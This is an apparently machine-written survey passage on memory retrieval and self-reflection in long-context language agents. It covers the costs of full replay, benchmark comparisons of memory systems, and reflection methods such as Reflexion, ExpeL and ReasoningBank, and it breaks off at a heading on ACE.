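# Memory Retrieval and Self-Reflection in Long-Context Language Agents: Benefits, Inference Cost and Context Noise

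## How language agents use context, memory and reflection

A language agent is a large language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result, and acts again. Coding assistants that edit and test software work this way, as do research assistants that search the web. A long task takes dozens or hundreds of these steps, and the accumulated text soon becomes too long for the model to process cheaply or use well. Agent memory refers to methods for choosing which parts of that text the model sees again, and in what form. Reflection is a step in which the model evaluates its past work and writes down what to change. Both require more model calls and more reading, and both can give the model wrong or useless text, so researchers disagree about when they are worth using.

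### The agent loop and the context

Anthropic's 2025 guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Besides the model, such a system includes a harness, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe as the ordinary computer code around the model that builds its input and carries out its requests.

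*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first combines instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request into one prompt. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the response is a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

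One pass of this loop is a turn. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) defines a turn as the model's reasoning, the action it takes, and the observation the environment returns. (Bolin uses the word more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the final answer.) The trajectory is the opening instructions followed by all the turns so far.

The context is all the text a model reads when it produces its next output. Developers measure it in tokens, which are chunks of text often smaller than a word. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, current Claude models have a window of up to one million tokens, and everything in the request counts toward it, including instructions, tool definitions, earlier messages and tool results.

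Van Duijn and colleagues describe a language model as a function, f(p) → a, which maps a prompt p to an answer a. A call leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so any information from the previous call has to be included in the next prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, explains that the harness re-sends the system prompt, the project's background files, every earlier message and every tool result with each new request. Similarly, a chatbot that seems to recall an earlier remark has just been sent the whole conversation again. Giving the agent its complete past record at every call is known as full replay and is the default approach.

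### Memory within a task and across tasks

Researchers use "memory" for two very different functions. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) distinguishes working memory, which tracks the state of the agent's current task, from experiential memory, which accumulates reusable knowledge over many tasks.

Working memory has to keep an agent on track during a long task. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) presents an agent that keeps a small set of notes on its progress through the plan and the facts it has verified. It can add, change or delete notes at any time. When it judges that its context is too long or cluttered, it calls a second tool that clears the history. It then continues with only the instructions, the original question and the notes in its context.

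Memory across tasks addresses a different failure, in which an agent repeats earlier work and mistakes. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, imagines a debugging assistant that works on the same software all week but keeps no lasting record, so every Monday it rediscovers the folder layout and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. The solution is a memory store, which is text that the harness keeps outside the context and makes available to later turns or tasks. Du uses categories from psychology to sort this text into episodic memory, which records particular events; semantic memory, which holds knowledge without the occasion on which the agent learned it; and procedural memory, such as tested code that the agent can run again. Consolidation means rewriting several memories into fewer, more general ones. For example, three episodes in which a user corrected a date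 format may become one semantic entry, "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY".

A developer could also change the model's parameters to store the new knowledge. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, call this internal memory, while external memory is held in files and databases. Van Duijn and colleagues judge such retraining too slow for most applications, where a user is waiting for the next response. Most of the dispute about agent memory therefore concerns external text, which affects the model only after the harness places it in the context.

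### Four operations, and where reflection enters

Du describes agent memory as a loop of reading and updating, with two equations:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step t, the model π chooses an action a based on the current input x, the memories that R selects from the store M, and the active goals g. U then updates the store using the input, the action, the environment's feedback o, and any reward signal r. The two steps form a loop because each action depends on stored memories and then affects what enters the store next.

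R and U break down into four operations. Writing adds an entry to the store. Retrieval selects entries and places them in the context, often by searching for stored text similar in meaning to the current request. Revision replaces an entry's content with newer or better information, and deletion removes the entry. *Verifiable Memory* (2026) gives the model tools to add, update and delete entries in the long-term store and to retrieve them into the context. Its other tools filter the context, restore earlier fragments of the same task, or replace older text with a summary. According to *Selective Forgetting* (2026), most earlier systems emphasize writing and reading entries over any principled way of removing them.

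Du thinks the most consequential part of a design may be who or what makes these choices. A programmer can fix the rules in advance, such as "summarize every n turns". The harness can offer memory tools to an ordinary model and let it decide when to use them. Or developers can train the model on memory operations and reward it when the task succeeds.

Agents use reflection mainly to produce content to write to memory. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reflection as a transformation that takes a finished trajectory and criteria for judging it, and returns a refined memory such as a critique or a correction. In practice, agents reflect at three points.

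- During a task, the model criticizes a draft and improves it before moving on. Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses one model with three prompts, for a first answer, for feedback and for a revision.
- After a failed attempt, the model writes an account of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, works like this, with separate prompts for acting, evaluating and reflecting.
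- Between tasks, the model looks across several trajectories for a pattern that should hold in future ones. Luo and colleagues call the result experience and require that it be far shorter than the trajectories behind it.

The last two produce short pieces of advice called lessons. For a coding agent, a lesson might be to install a missing package before running a project's tests. How much a lesson should be trusted depends partly on where the verdict came from. Luo and colleagues distinguish reflection that relies only on the model's own knowledge from reflection based on an outside signal, such as the outcome of an action. In the first case, the model that made the mistake also has to find it. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that the term "self-reflection" is somewhat anthropomorphic, and that whether the model or the surrounding harness does the reflecting is open to debate.

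### Three ways a memory can hurt

Even a correct and useful memory takes up context space and costs money. Keeping a 500-token entry at the start of the context for 50 calls adds 25,000 input tokens in total. The calls that write and retrieve the entry add to the cost.

A memory can also add context noise, which is text in the context that is irrelevant, outdated, wrong or repeated and can mislead the model. Tool output can easily add noise too, because one command may return a whole file or a long test log when only two lines matter. Anthropic's guide to context engineering uses "context rot" for the finding that models recall information less accurately as the context grows. It describes the decline as gradual, and steeper in some models than in others. Retrieval does not automatically solve the problem. Huang and colleagues point out that fetching too many memories adds noise, while fetching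 too few can leave out history that the task needs.

The third danger is false memories. Some entries are wrong from the start because the model misread a result or drew the wrong lesson, and Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many later steps. Others were once correct but are now out of date. Suppose an agent stored a customer's address in March and a new one in June. Both entries match a search for the address. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) examined traces of agents that retrieved both old and new values, and found that an agent might average them, ask the user, or pick the old one, because nothing in the retrieved text marked which was current. Luo and colleagues note that stale entries are hard to catch because they can remain highly relevant in meaning and fail without any obvious sign.

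A regression occurs when memory makes an agent fail at a task that it solves without memory. An average success rate can hide regressions because tasks that the agent solves only with memory offset them.

### How much text a run reads

Under full replay the total amount of reading grows much faster than the record itself. Suppose the context starts at s tokens, each turn adds d tokens, and the run takes T calls. The first call reads s tokens, the second s + d, the third s + 2d, and the last s + (T − 1)d. The starting text appears in all T calls, which contributes Ts. The additions contribute d(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (T − 1)), and the sum in brackets equals T(T − 1)/2. So:

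$$\text{total tokens read} = Ts + \frac{dT(T-1)}{2}$$

For example, a coding agent with s = 5,000, d = 2,000 and T = 50 reads 2.7 million tokens in total, 250,000 from the starting text and 2,450,000 from the accumulated turns. That is about 26 times the length of its last context, which holds only 103,000 tokens, or about a tenth of a one-million-token window.

The example's figures are realistic. A simulated Claude Code session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window* opens with a system prompt of 4,200 tokens. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that tool output makes up around 84% of an average turn in SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. At that share, each turn of the example contains 1,680 tokens of tool output and 320 tokens written by the model, and rereading old tool output accounts for about 2.06 million of the 2.7 million tokens. The model reads roughly 170 tokens for every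 one it writes. *The Harness Effect* (2026), which derives the same quadratic growth, cites ratios near 100 to 1 for agents in production.

Because T is squared in the formula, the number of turns matters most once a run is long. Doubling the example to 100 turns raises the total to 10.4 million tokens, nearly four times as many. The developer doesn't fully control the number of turns. In *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026), the same task in the same configuration took from 7 to 18 turns. With the example's values of s and d, 7 turns would use 77,000 tokens and 18 would use 396,000. A memory that saves an agent several turns can therefore offset many of the tokens it adds to the context, while one that misleads the agent into taking extra turns adds far more tokens than the memory itself contains.

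The work of reading each token also grows with the length of the context. Nearly all current language models use attention, a mechanism that relates each token to the others in the context, so n tokens give on the order of n² pairs. To avoid repeating that work for every new token it generates, the model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache. Prompt caching extends this reuse across calls. The provider keeps the computation for the beginning of a request, reuses it when the next request begins with exactly the same text, and bills that part at a reduced rate. In the example, only 103,000 of the 2.7 million tokens are new to the call that reads them, and caching can in principle cover the rest.

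The match has to be exact. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, a change anywhere in the cached text forces the system to recompute everything after it. Bolin reports that Codex once had cache misses just because it listed its tools in an inconsistent order. An agent that shortens or rewrites its history therefore has less to read but loses part of the cache. Caching also doesn't reduce noise, because cached tokens still occupy the context window and the model still attends to them.

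### Five positions and four questions

Researchers and developers have drawn five different conclusions about what an agent should do with its growing record.

- Keep the full record, because any selection may discard the one detail that matters later, and large windows and caching make rereading bearable.
- Reflect on experience and store the lessons, so that the agent does not have to make the same mistake twice.
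- Retrieve only the relevant memories, so that the store can grow while the context stays small.
- Prune by simple rules, for instance by observation masking, which replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder, because most old output is dead weight and a rule needs no extra model call.
- Train the agent to manage its own memory, because what deserves keeping depends on the task and neither a fixed rule nor an untrained model judges it well.

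These positions differ on four questions. Does extra context make answers worse, or can a good model ignore what it does not need? Does reflection help more than giving the agent another attempt? Do stored lessons stay accurate, and do agents use them well? And how much inference does each approach require, counting every call, including those that summarize, reflect and search the store?

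## The case for keeping the full record

A model that summarizes a record, or extracts facts from it, must choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, call each such rewriting "a bet placed before the question is known". An order number that looks unimportant on turn 12 can be the only thing that matters on turn 90, and if the harness has discarded it, no search can recover it. Text is cheap to store, so on this view the agent should keep everything and choose what to read when it needs the information. Li and colleagues cite a field study of 345 email users in which searching worked better than sorting messages into folders beforehand.

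### In the context or in files

The simplest way to keep the record is full replay, which requires no relevance judgments or search queries. It works until the record outgrows the context window, and a larger window only delays that point. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, with a window of 32,768 tokens on streams of 33,000 to 968,000 tokens. Full replay scored zero on questions about exact details in those streams.

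The alternative is to keep the record in plain files and let the agent search them. Yang and colleagues' system, GrepMem, works as follows:

1. The harness appends every message, tool call and tool output to a text log and never edits it.
2. When the context nears its limit, the model writes a summary. The harness restarts the context with the original task and that summary.
3. From then on the model can search the log with a tool based on grep, a standard command that prints the lines of a file matching a pattern. The model chooses the pattern, for instance a name or an ID.
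4. The tool returns the matching lines with their neighbors and the turn they came from. The model can ask for more matches, or just for a count.
5. The model reads the result and either continues the task or searches again.

The agent still summarizes, but it can go back to the full record for details the summary left out. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex don't need a special tool for this, because they can already write, search and open files through shell commands.

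After the same training for each method, GrepMem answered 97% of questions about stored values and 95% of questions about service logs. Summarization alone scored 14% and 7%, and observation masking scored 21% and 7%. GrepMem's advantage nearly disappeared on questions about causes and changes in agent trajectories, where it scored 46.1% against 45.2% for summarization and used 2.3 times as many tokens. A good summary often preserves that kind of information. The benefit of keeping the log also depends on how well the model searches it. On sets of research questions, the untrained model did better with summaries alone (45.2%) than with both summaries and the log (40.9%), but after training it did better with both.

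### Two tests of conversational memory

Most comparisons of full context with memory systems use two benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. LoCoMo, which Maharana and colleagues introduced in 2024, has ten dialogues and 1,986 questions about them. According to *The Sleeping Agent* (2026), the dialogues average about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, over as many as 32 sessions. Some questions require one fact, while others require several facts or reasoning about dates. Adversarial questions have no answer in the dialogue, and the agent should say so. *The Sleeping Agent* leaves these questions out of its main score because an agent that has lost its memories would do well on them.

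LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. In the standard version, LongMemEval-S, each history is about 115,000 tokens long, and most of its sessions are irrelevant to the question. The test covers five abilities: finding a stated fact, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about time, using the latest version of a fact that changed, and declining to answer when the history lacks the information.

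Both tests favor full replay in that their histories fit in a one-million-token context window. A LoCoMo dialogue fills less than 2% of it, and a LongMemEval-S history about 12%.

The strongest result for full replay comes from Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*. They compared GPT-5-mini reading the whole history with the same model reading 20 facts retrieved by Mem0, an open-source system that extracts short facts from conversations. Full history won by 92.9% to 57.7% on LoCoMo and by 82.4% to 49.0% on LongMemEval. Mem0 had reduced histories of roughly 101,600 tokens to about 2,900, and a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did the extracting. (The memory system did become cheaper after about ten questions on the same history.)

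Mem0's score varies enormously from paper to paper, though. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) lists it at 92.5% on LoCoMo, and its own system at 93.6% there and 95.6% on LongMemEval. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) notes that several practitioners could not reproduce published LoCoMo scores with Mem0's own benchmark code, and found a bug in how that code grades refusals. Scores from different papers are therefore a poor guide, and comparisons within one study, with the same model and grader, are more informative. The table gives three such studies on LongMemEval-S, two of them from October 2026: He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*

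| Answering model | Study | Full context (%) | Best search of raw history (%) | Memory systems that rewrite history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | He and colleagues | 84.0 | 90.0 | 63.0–84.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | He and colleagues | 68.4 | 81.4 | 58.8–79.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | He and colleagues | 58.6 | 72.2 | 31.8–71.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Zhou and colleagues | 22.2 | 78.0 | 46.4–64.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Li and colleagues | 82.0 | 93.2 | 48.0–86.0 |

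How well full replay works depends heavily on the model. With GPT-5.6 Luna it matched or beat all eleven memory systems, but with each of the two smaller Qwen models in the same study it lost to nine of them. The 22.2% is an extreme case. The model probably failed mainly because it handles long input badly, since Zhou and colleagues' limit of the latest 100,000 tokens removes only a small part of a typical history. Other recent results are also mixed. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), full context scored 66.6% on LongMemEval with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the best memory system scored 65.6%. In *Recall What Is Missing* (2026), full context scored 74% to 75% on LoCoMo with two smaller models, while the paper's own method of reading a memory store scored 87% with GPT-4o-mini.

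Searching the raw history, by contrast, beat every memory system in all five rows. So the evidence for keeping the original text is better than that for rereading all of it. He and colleagues also added raw-history search to existing memory systems, which raised one, SimpleMem, from 73.6% to 82.8% with Qwen3.6-27B. They caution that many of these questions suit simple search, since one passage often contains the answer. On MINT-Eval, a harder test in which many facts interfere with one another, full context came first with GPT-5.6 Luna, and two memory systems beat raw search.

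### The agent has to search well

Li and colleagues' system, ReFind, shows how much the search method matters. The agent picks keywords and gets back the five best-matching turns, each with two turns on either side. It can restrict the dates, and the tool favors sessions with several matches and skips those it has already returned. After up to four rounds of searching, the model answers from the passages it saved. Accuracy on LongMemEval-S fell from 93.2% to 84.7% with a single search, and to 78.7% with four rounds of keyword search but none of the other features. On 15 questions with histories of about 500,000 tokens, ReFind reached 89.3%, compared with 53.3% for full context. Both samples are small (the LongMemEval-S test used 50 questions), and Li and colleagues took most of the competing scores from another paper.

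The harness also affects accuracy. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, tested several agents on 116 LongMemEval questions. GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 93.1% when grep results appeared directly in the context, but 55.2% when the harness wrote them to a file that the model had to open. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in the team's own harness and 76.7% in Claude Code. The second gap is uncertain, since Claude Code scored 94.0% on the full histories in another experiment in the same paper. Grep also misses a relevant passage if the agent never guesses a word that occurs in it.

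### Why agent trajectories are harder to condense

Chats contain repetition and small talk that a summary can safely drop. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *AMA-Bench* that agent trajectories contain little such filler. They consist largely of machine output such as tables, JSON and code, and each action changes the situation in which the next one takes place. Their benchmark has 2,496 questions about real trajectories from six areas, including web browsing, software engineering and database queries. The questions test whether an agent can recall events and their order, identify what made an action possible, track how a state changed, and pick out the essential information.

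On these trajectories, which average 57,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B answered 52% of questions correctly with the full record in its context. The best existing memory system with the same model reached 46%, and Mem0 reached 21%. GPT-5.2 with the full record got 72%.

To find where the memory systems lose information, Zhao and colleagues used BabyAI, a simulated grid world where they knew exactly which turns held the evidence. The model scored 46% when given those raw turns, and between 27% and 37% when given each system's stored version of them. When the systems also had to find the evidence themselves, scores fell to between 20% and 26%. MemoryBank lost almost everything in the rewriting, while HippoRAG2, which stores facts as a graph of linked entities, lost more in retrieval.

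Structure can still help if it suits the material. Zhao and colleagues built AMA-Agent, which links states in a graph of causes and effects and gives the model tools to follow the links or search by keyword. It scored 57%, five points above full context. Its score fell to 43% without the graph and to 44% without the tools. Full-context performance also declined on synthetic trajectories longer than 32,000 tokens.

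### Eight systems and a search harness

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, asked which approach works across different kinds of task. They compared eight systems, one of them plain full context, with DCI-Lite, a harness that keeps the raw text and lets the model search it with grep and read passages. The five task families were:

- personal chat, from LoCoMo;
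- HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from a collection of 9,811 passages;
- agent trajectories, from three areas of AMA-Bench;
- memory stress tests, such as resolving contradictory facts;
- live tasks, in which the agent does simulated household chores, shops or plans travel.

Qwen3-32B built the memories and answered the questions, except on the household tasks, which used a smaller model. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods on each benchmark and averaged the ranks, so lower is better. The trajectory column below is the plain average of the three areas.

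| Method | LoCoMo (%) | Agent trajectories (%) | HotpotQA (%) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI-Lite | 45.0 | 31.6 | 87.5 | 3.67 |
| Full context | 61.5 | 35.4 | 58.0 | 4.00 |
| HippoRAG | 58.0 | 20.8 | 83.5 | 4.17 |
| LightMem | 62.0 | 16.8 | 78.5 | 5.11 |
| Mem-T | 66.5 | 22.7 | 63.5 | 6.06 |

DCI-Lite came first by a narrow margin, and for most benchmarks it was tested on samples of 200 questions or fewer. It did best where the collection was far too large for the context window. On LoCoMo, which fits easily in the window, it scored 16.5 points below full context. About 61% of LoCoMo questions need information from several places, so finding one good passage is often not enough.

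Chen and colleagues attribute the harness's breadth to active control, meaning that the model sees the question before it searches, reads what it finds, and can search again. To support this, they had GPT-5.5 judge whether each system's store still contained the answers to 60 trajectory questions. HippoRAG's store contained the answer for 10% of them. HippoRAG records relations between entities, so it had dropped the step numbers needed to say, for example, how often an agent scrolled before leaving a product page. PlugMem, which keeps the raw record among its stores, still had the answer for 98%, yet it answered only 17% to 25% of the questions in each area correctly. Its retriever returns one compact note, and the answering model cannot retrieve more.

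The PlugMem result is good evidence that keeping information is not enough, but weaker evidence that giving the agent control solves the problem. AMA-Agent also has search tools, and in Chen and colleagues' tests it did worse than full context in all three trajectory areas, contrary to Zhao and colleagues' own result. Chen and colleagues had to adapt its code because the released version did not match the paper, which may explain part of the difference.

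Using raw text also avoids the computation needed to build an index. On AMA-Bench, DCI-Lite used about 8,800 tokens per question and full context used 32,800. HippoRAG used 12,800, plus 163,100 per question to build its store. The building tokens per question fall as more questions share a store, and HippoRAG caught up with DCI-Lite at about 32 questions per trajectory. LightMem, which builds a lighter store of summaries, caught up at only two. Token counts can understate delays, because some systems make many small calls in sequence and reuse little cached text. HippoRAG took about three and a half hours to index a 2,000-passage subset of HotpotQA on one Nvidia B200 chip, while DCI-Lite needed no index.

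### AutoMEM

The harness did badly where answers were scattered, so Chen and colleagues added an index to it. In the resulting system, AutoMEM, a planning call chooses one of four actions: search the raw text, read a particular record, send the whole collection to the answering model if it is short, or query a graph built from LightMem's summaries. A second call checks whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, the call identifies what is missing and the planner runs again. A final call writes the answer.

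AutoMEM scored 67.3% on LoCoMo, 22.3 points above DCI-Lite and 5.8 above full context. Its 0.8-point lead over Mem-T, a trained memory system, is within sampling noise. When AutoMEM is included in the ranking, its average rank is 3.10, compared with 4.10 for DCI-Lite and 4.93 for full context. Because of its extra calls, the full loop used 24,800 tokens per question on LoCoMo, not counting the index, while full context used 19,800. A version limited to one round used 6,900 and scored 63.5%. AutoMEM is a compromise that keeps the raw record available but also has the agent use summaries prepared in advance.

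On the live tasks, no method clearly beat the others. In the household simulation, the agent succeeded 46.7% of the time with full context and at most 43.3% with a memory system. Chen and colleagues raised success to 71.7% by writing a short sheet of rules from expert trajectories and putting it in the prompt. The agents had not gotten that kind of procedural advice from their own records. He and colleagues found that strategies distilled from past trajectories could beat the raw trajectories on web tasks, although several memory methods did worse than raw trajectories on tool use.

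## The case for reflecting on experience and storing lessons

Chen and colleagues wrote the rule sheet for their household agents themselves. Supporters of reflection want agents to write such rules from their own experience, because they think agents learn poorly from raw trajectories. Luo and colleagues point out that trajectories contain hallucinations, faulty reasoning and attempts that led nowhere. They add that agents tend to follow past successes closely, so even a corrected trajectory can mislead an agent when the situation changes slightly. A failed trajectory also doesn't show which step was the mistake. Supporters therefore think a few sentences on why an attempt succeeded or failed are more useful to the agent than the full record.

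### Retrying a task with a written critique

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, divided the work among an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model, which can all be one language model. The method works as follows:

1. The actor attempts the task and produces a trajectory.
2. The evaluator scores it. Depending on the task, it compares the answer with the correct one, runs tests, applies a hand-written rule or asks a language model.
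3. If the attempt failed, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections. It then writes what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The harness stores this text, usually keeping only the last one to three reflections. It resets the task, and the actor tries again with the reflections in its context.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of tries. The third step is the hardest because a verdict of "fail" applies to the whole trajectory, and the model has to work out which action caused the failure. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

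One of the paper's examples comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched the drawers, found both a mug and a lamp on desk 1, and picked up the mug. It then walked to desk 2, which had no lamp, tried twice to use one there, and failed. In its reflection, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that it would start next time at desk 1, where the lamp was. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp, finishing in three actions.

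The agent's explanation was partly wrong, since the agent picked up the mug first again without harm. Only the lamp's location helped, and that is useless in any other room.

Agents that wrote reflections made large gains in the 2023 experiments. With GPT-3, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of retries, 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without writing reflections. With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% on 100 HotpotQA questions and from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Shinn and colleagues also tested HotpotQA agents that already had the relevant passages. Giving these agents a written reflection along with their previous trajectory raised accuracy by eight points over giving them the trajectory alone.

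### The agent has to know whether it failed

These gains depended on the evaluator. On HotpotQA it checked each attempt against the reference answer, so the agent knew for certain when it was wrong. A deployed assistant rarely gets that information. On programming problems the model had to write its own tests, and Shinn and colleagues measured how much these mattered on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the language Rust:

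| Version | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 60 |
| Reflection without tests | 52 |
| Tests without written reflection | 60 |
| Tests and reflection | 68 |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell whether its program already worked, and it made harmful edits. With tests but no reflection, it saw the errors but failed to fix them. The last row suggests that reflection added something beyond the chance to try again, although the eight-point gain amounts to only four of the 50 problems.

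Reflexion can also lower accuracy when the model writes bad tests. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. The agent stopped as soon as its own tests passed, but about 16% of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval. The model must also be able to diagnose its own mistakes. StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, solved 26% of HumanEval with or without Reflexion. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its reflections were not helpful.

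### ExpeL: rules that carry over to new tasks

A Reflexion agent keeps its reflections only for the task at hand. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) wanted an agent that could practice on some tasks and then do better on others at the first attempt.

Their agent practices with Reflexion-style retries, and the harness saves all its trajectories. GPT-4 then reads them in batches, each containing either a failure and a success on the same task or several successes on different tasks. After each batch, it updates a list of general rules by adding, editing, upvoting or downvoting them. A new rule starts with an importance count of two. An edit or upvote raises the count by one, a downvote lowers it by one, and the harness deletes the rule if the count reaches zero. The voting guards against rules drawn from an unrepresentative trajectory, since even a successful run may contain poor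 decisions.

The list stops changing when practice ends. For each new task, the harness puts the whole list into the prompt, along with successful trajectories from the most similar practice tasks. With GPT-3.5 as the acting model, success rose from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld. Reflexion reached 40% and 54% on the same tests, but only after three retries.

Under one ALFWorld rule, an agent searching for an item should "consider its nature and its typical usage". An agent without the rule looked for a pan in drawers and on countertops and did not find it in time. With the rule, the agent checked the stove burners first and found it. That advice applies in any kitchen, unlike the location of a particular lamp. Rules learned from HotpotQA also helped on a different kind of task. After GPT-4 adapted them using a few examples, they raised accuracy on FEVER, a fact-checking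 test, from 63% to 70%.

Two of ExpeL's results complicate the case for lessons. On ALFWorld, the agent scored 55% with retrieved trajectories alone and 50% with rules alone, though on HotpotQA the rules did better, by 36% to 31%. So a raw trajectory can be a good example if it records a success on a similar task and the new task needs much the same actions. In the other result, HotpotQA accuracy dropped from 39% to 29%, almost to the level without any learning, when Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4, which wrote the rules, the agent's reflections from practice as well as the trajectories. They suspect that some reflections contained hallucinations that misled GPT-4. As the mug example shows, an agent can easily explain its failure wrongly and still succeed on the retry.

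### Agent Workflow Memory: reusable procedures

A lesson can also be a procedure. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had a model extract routines, called workflows, from the trajectories of web-browsing agents. Each workflow has a short description of its goal and a series of steps, and each step records the page's state, the reasoning and the action. The model replaces specific values with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". Workflows are meant to cover parts of tasks that recur often, such as searching for a product, rather than whole tasks, such as buying cat food and having it delivered.

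The model can extract workflows in advance from solved examples, or the agent can build them as it works. In the second case, a language model judges each finished task, and the harness adds workflows only from tasks judged successful. All the workflows for a website then go into the agent's prompt for the next task on that site. Later workflows can build on earlier ones. On a map site, an agent first learned to find a place by its name, then used those steps to start a longer workflow for finding its zip code.

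WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. GPT-4 with workflows completed 35.5% of them, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that had no human-written guidance. It took about two fewer steps per task than a comparable agent without workflows. Many of the tasks share a template, which makes workflows easy to reuse, so Wang and colleagues repeated the test with one task from each template. The agent still completed 33.2%, compared with 20.5% for the comparable agent without workflows.

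### ReasoningBank: strategies from successes and failures

Agent Workflow Memory discards failed attempts. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReasoningBank* that failed attempts contain some of the most useful lessons, and that a strategy transfers better than a sequence of clicks.

After each task, the agent's own model labels the trajectory a success or a failure without seeing the correct answer. It then writes up to three memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The items explain why a successful approach worked, or what caused a failure and how to prevent it. The prompt forbids references to particular websites or queries. The harness adds the items to the store and never edits or removes them. For each new task, it finds the most similar past task and places that task's items in the system prompt. The agent has to state at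 each step whether it will use them.

In one case the user asked for the date of their first purchase from a shop. An agent without memory looked at the "Recent Orders" table and gave the date of the latest purchase. With a stored hint to check the full order history, the agent went through all the pages and found the right date.

Ouyang and colleagues compared four kinds of memory on 684 WebArena tasks. They used the same retrieval method for each, so the main difference was what the agent stored. Synapse, an earlier method, stores successful trajectories as they are.

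| What the agent stores | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Raw trajectories (Synapse) | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| Workflows (Agent Workflow Memory) | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| Strategies (ReasoningBank) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |

This is the clearest evidence here that the form of a memory matters. Raw trajectories added at most 1.6 points, while strategies added between 4.6 and 8.3. Workflows helped much less than in the 2024 paper, and with Claude they did slightly worse than no memory. They may be less useful to the newer models, or the shared retrieval method may have hurt their results, since the original method showed every workflow for the site. ReasoningBank also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's fix rate from 54.0% to 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs.

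Lessons from failures account for only part of the advantage. On the 187 shopping tasks, ReasoningBank scored 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures, a difference of about six tasks. Adding failures to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%. A plausible reason is that procedures copied from failed attempts lead the agent to repeat the same mistakes.

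The model labeled only 72.7% of the shopping trajectories correctly, but success hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that were right between 70% and 90% of the time. This is more encouraging than Reflexion's results with bad tests. But we can learn little from an average over a few hundred tasks about the effect of a single false lesson in a long-lived store. Du warns that an agent that wrongly concludes a service always rejects some setting will avoid that setting, and so never collect the evidence to correct itself.

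Success on the shopping tasks rose from 39.0% without memory to 49.7% with the lessons from one past task, but it fell to 46.0% with lessons from two and 44.4% with lessons from four. Improving the quality of the lessons also helped. When the agent attempted each task five times and drew its lessons by comparing the five trajectories, the success rate of a single attempt with Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 48.8% to 51.8% on the full benchmark, though this requires roughly five times as much work per task.

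### ACE: a playbook that grows by small edits

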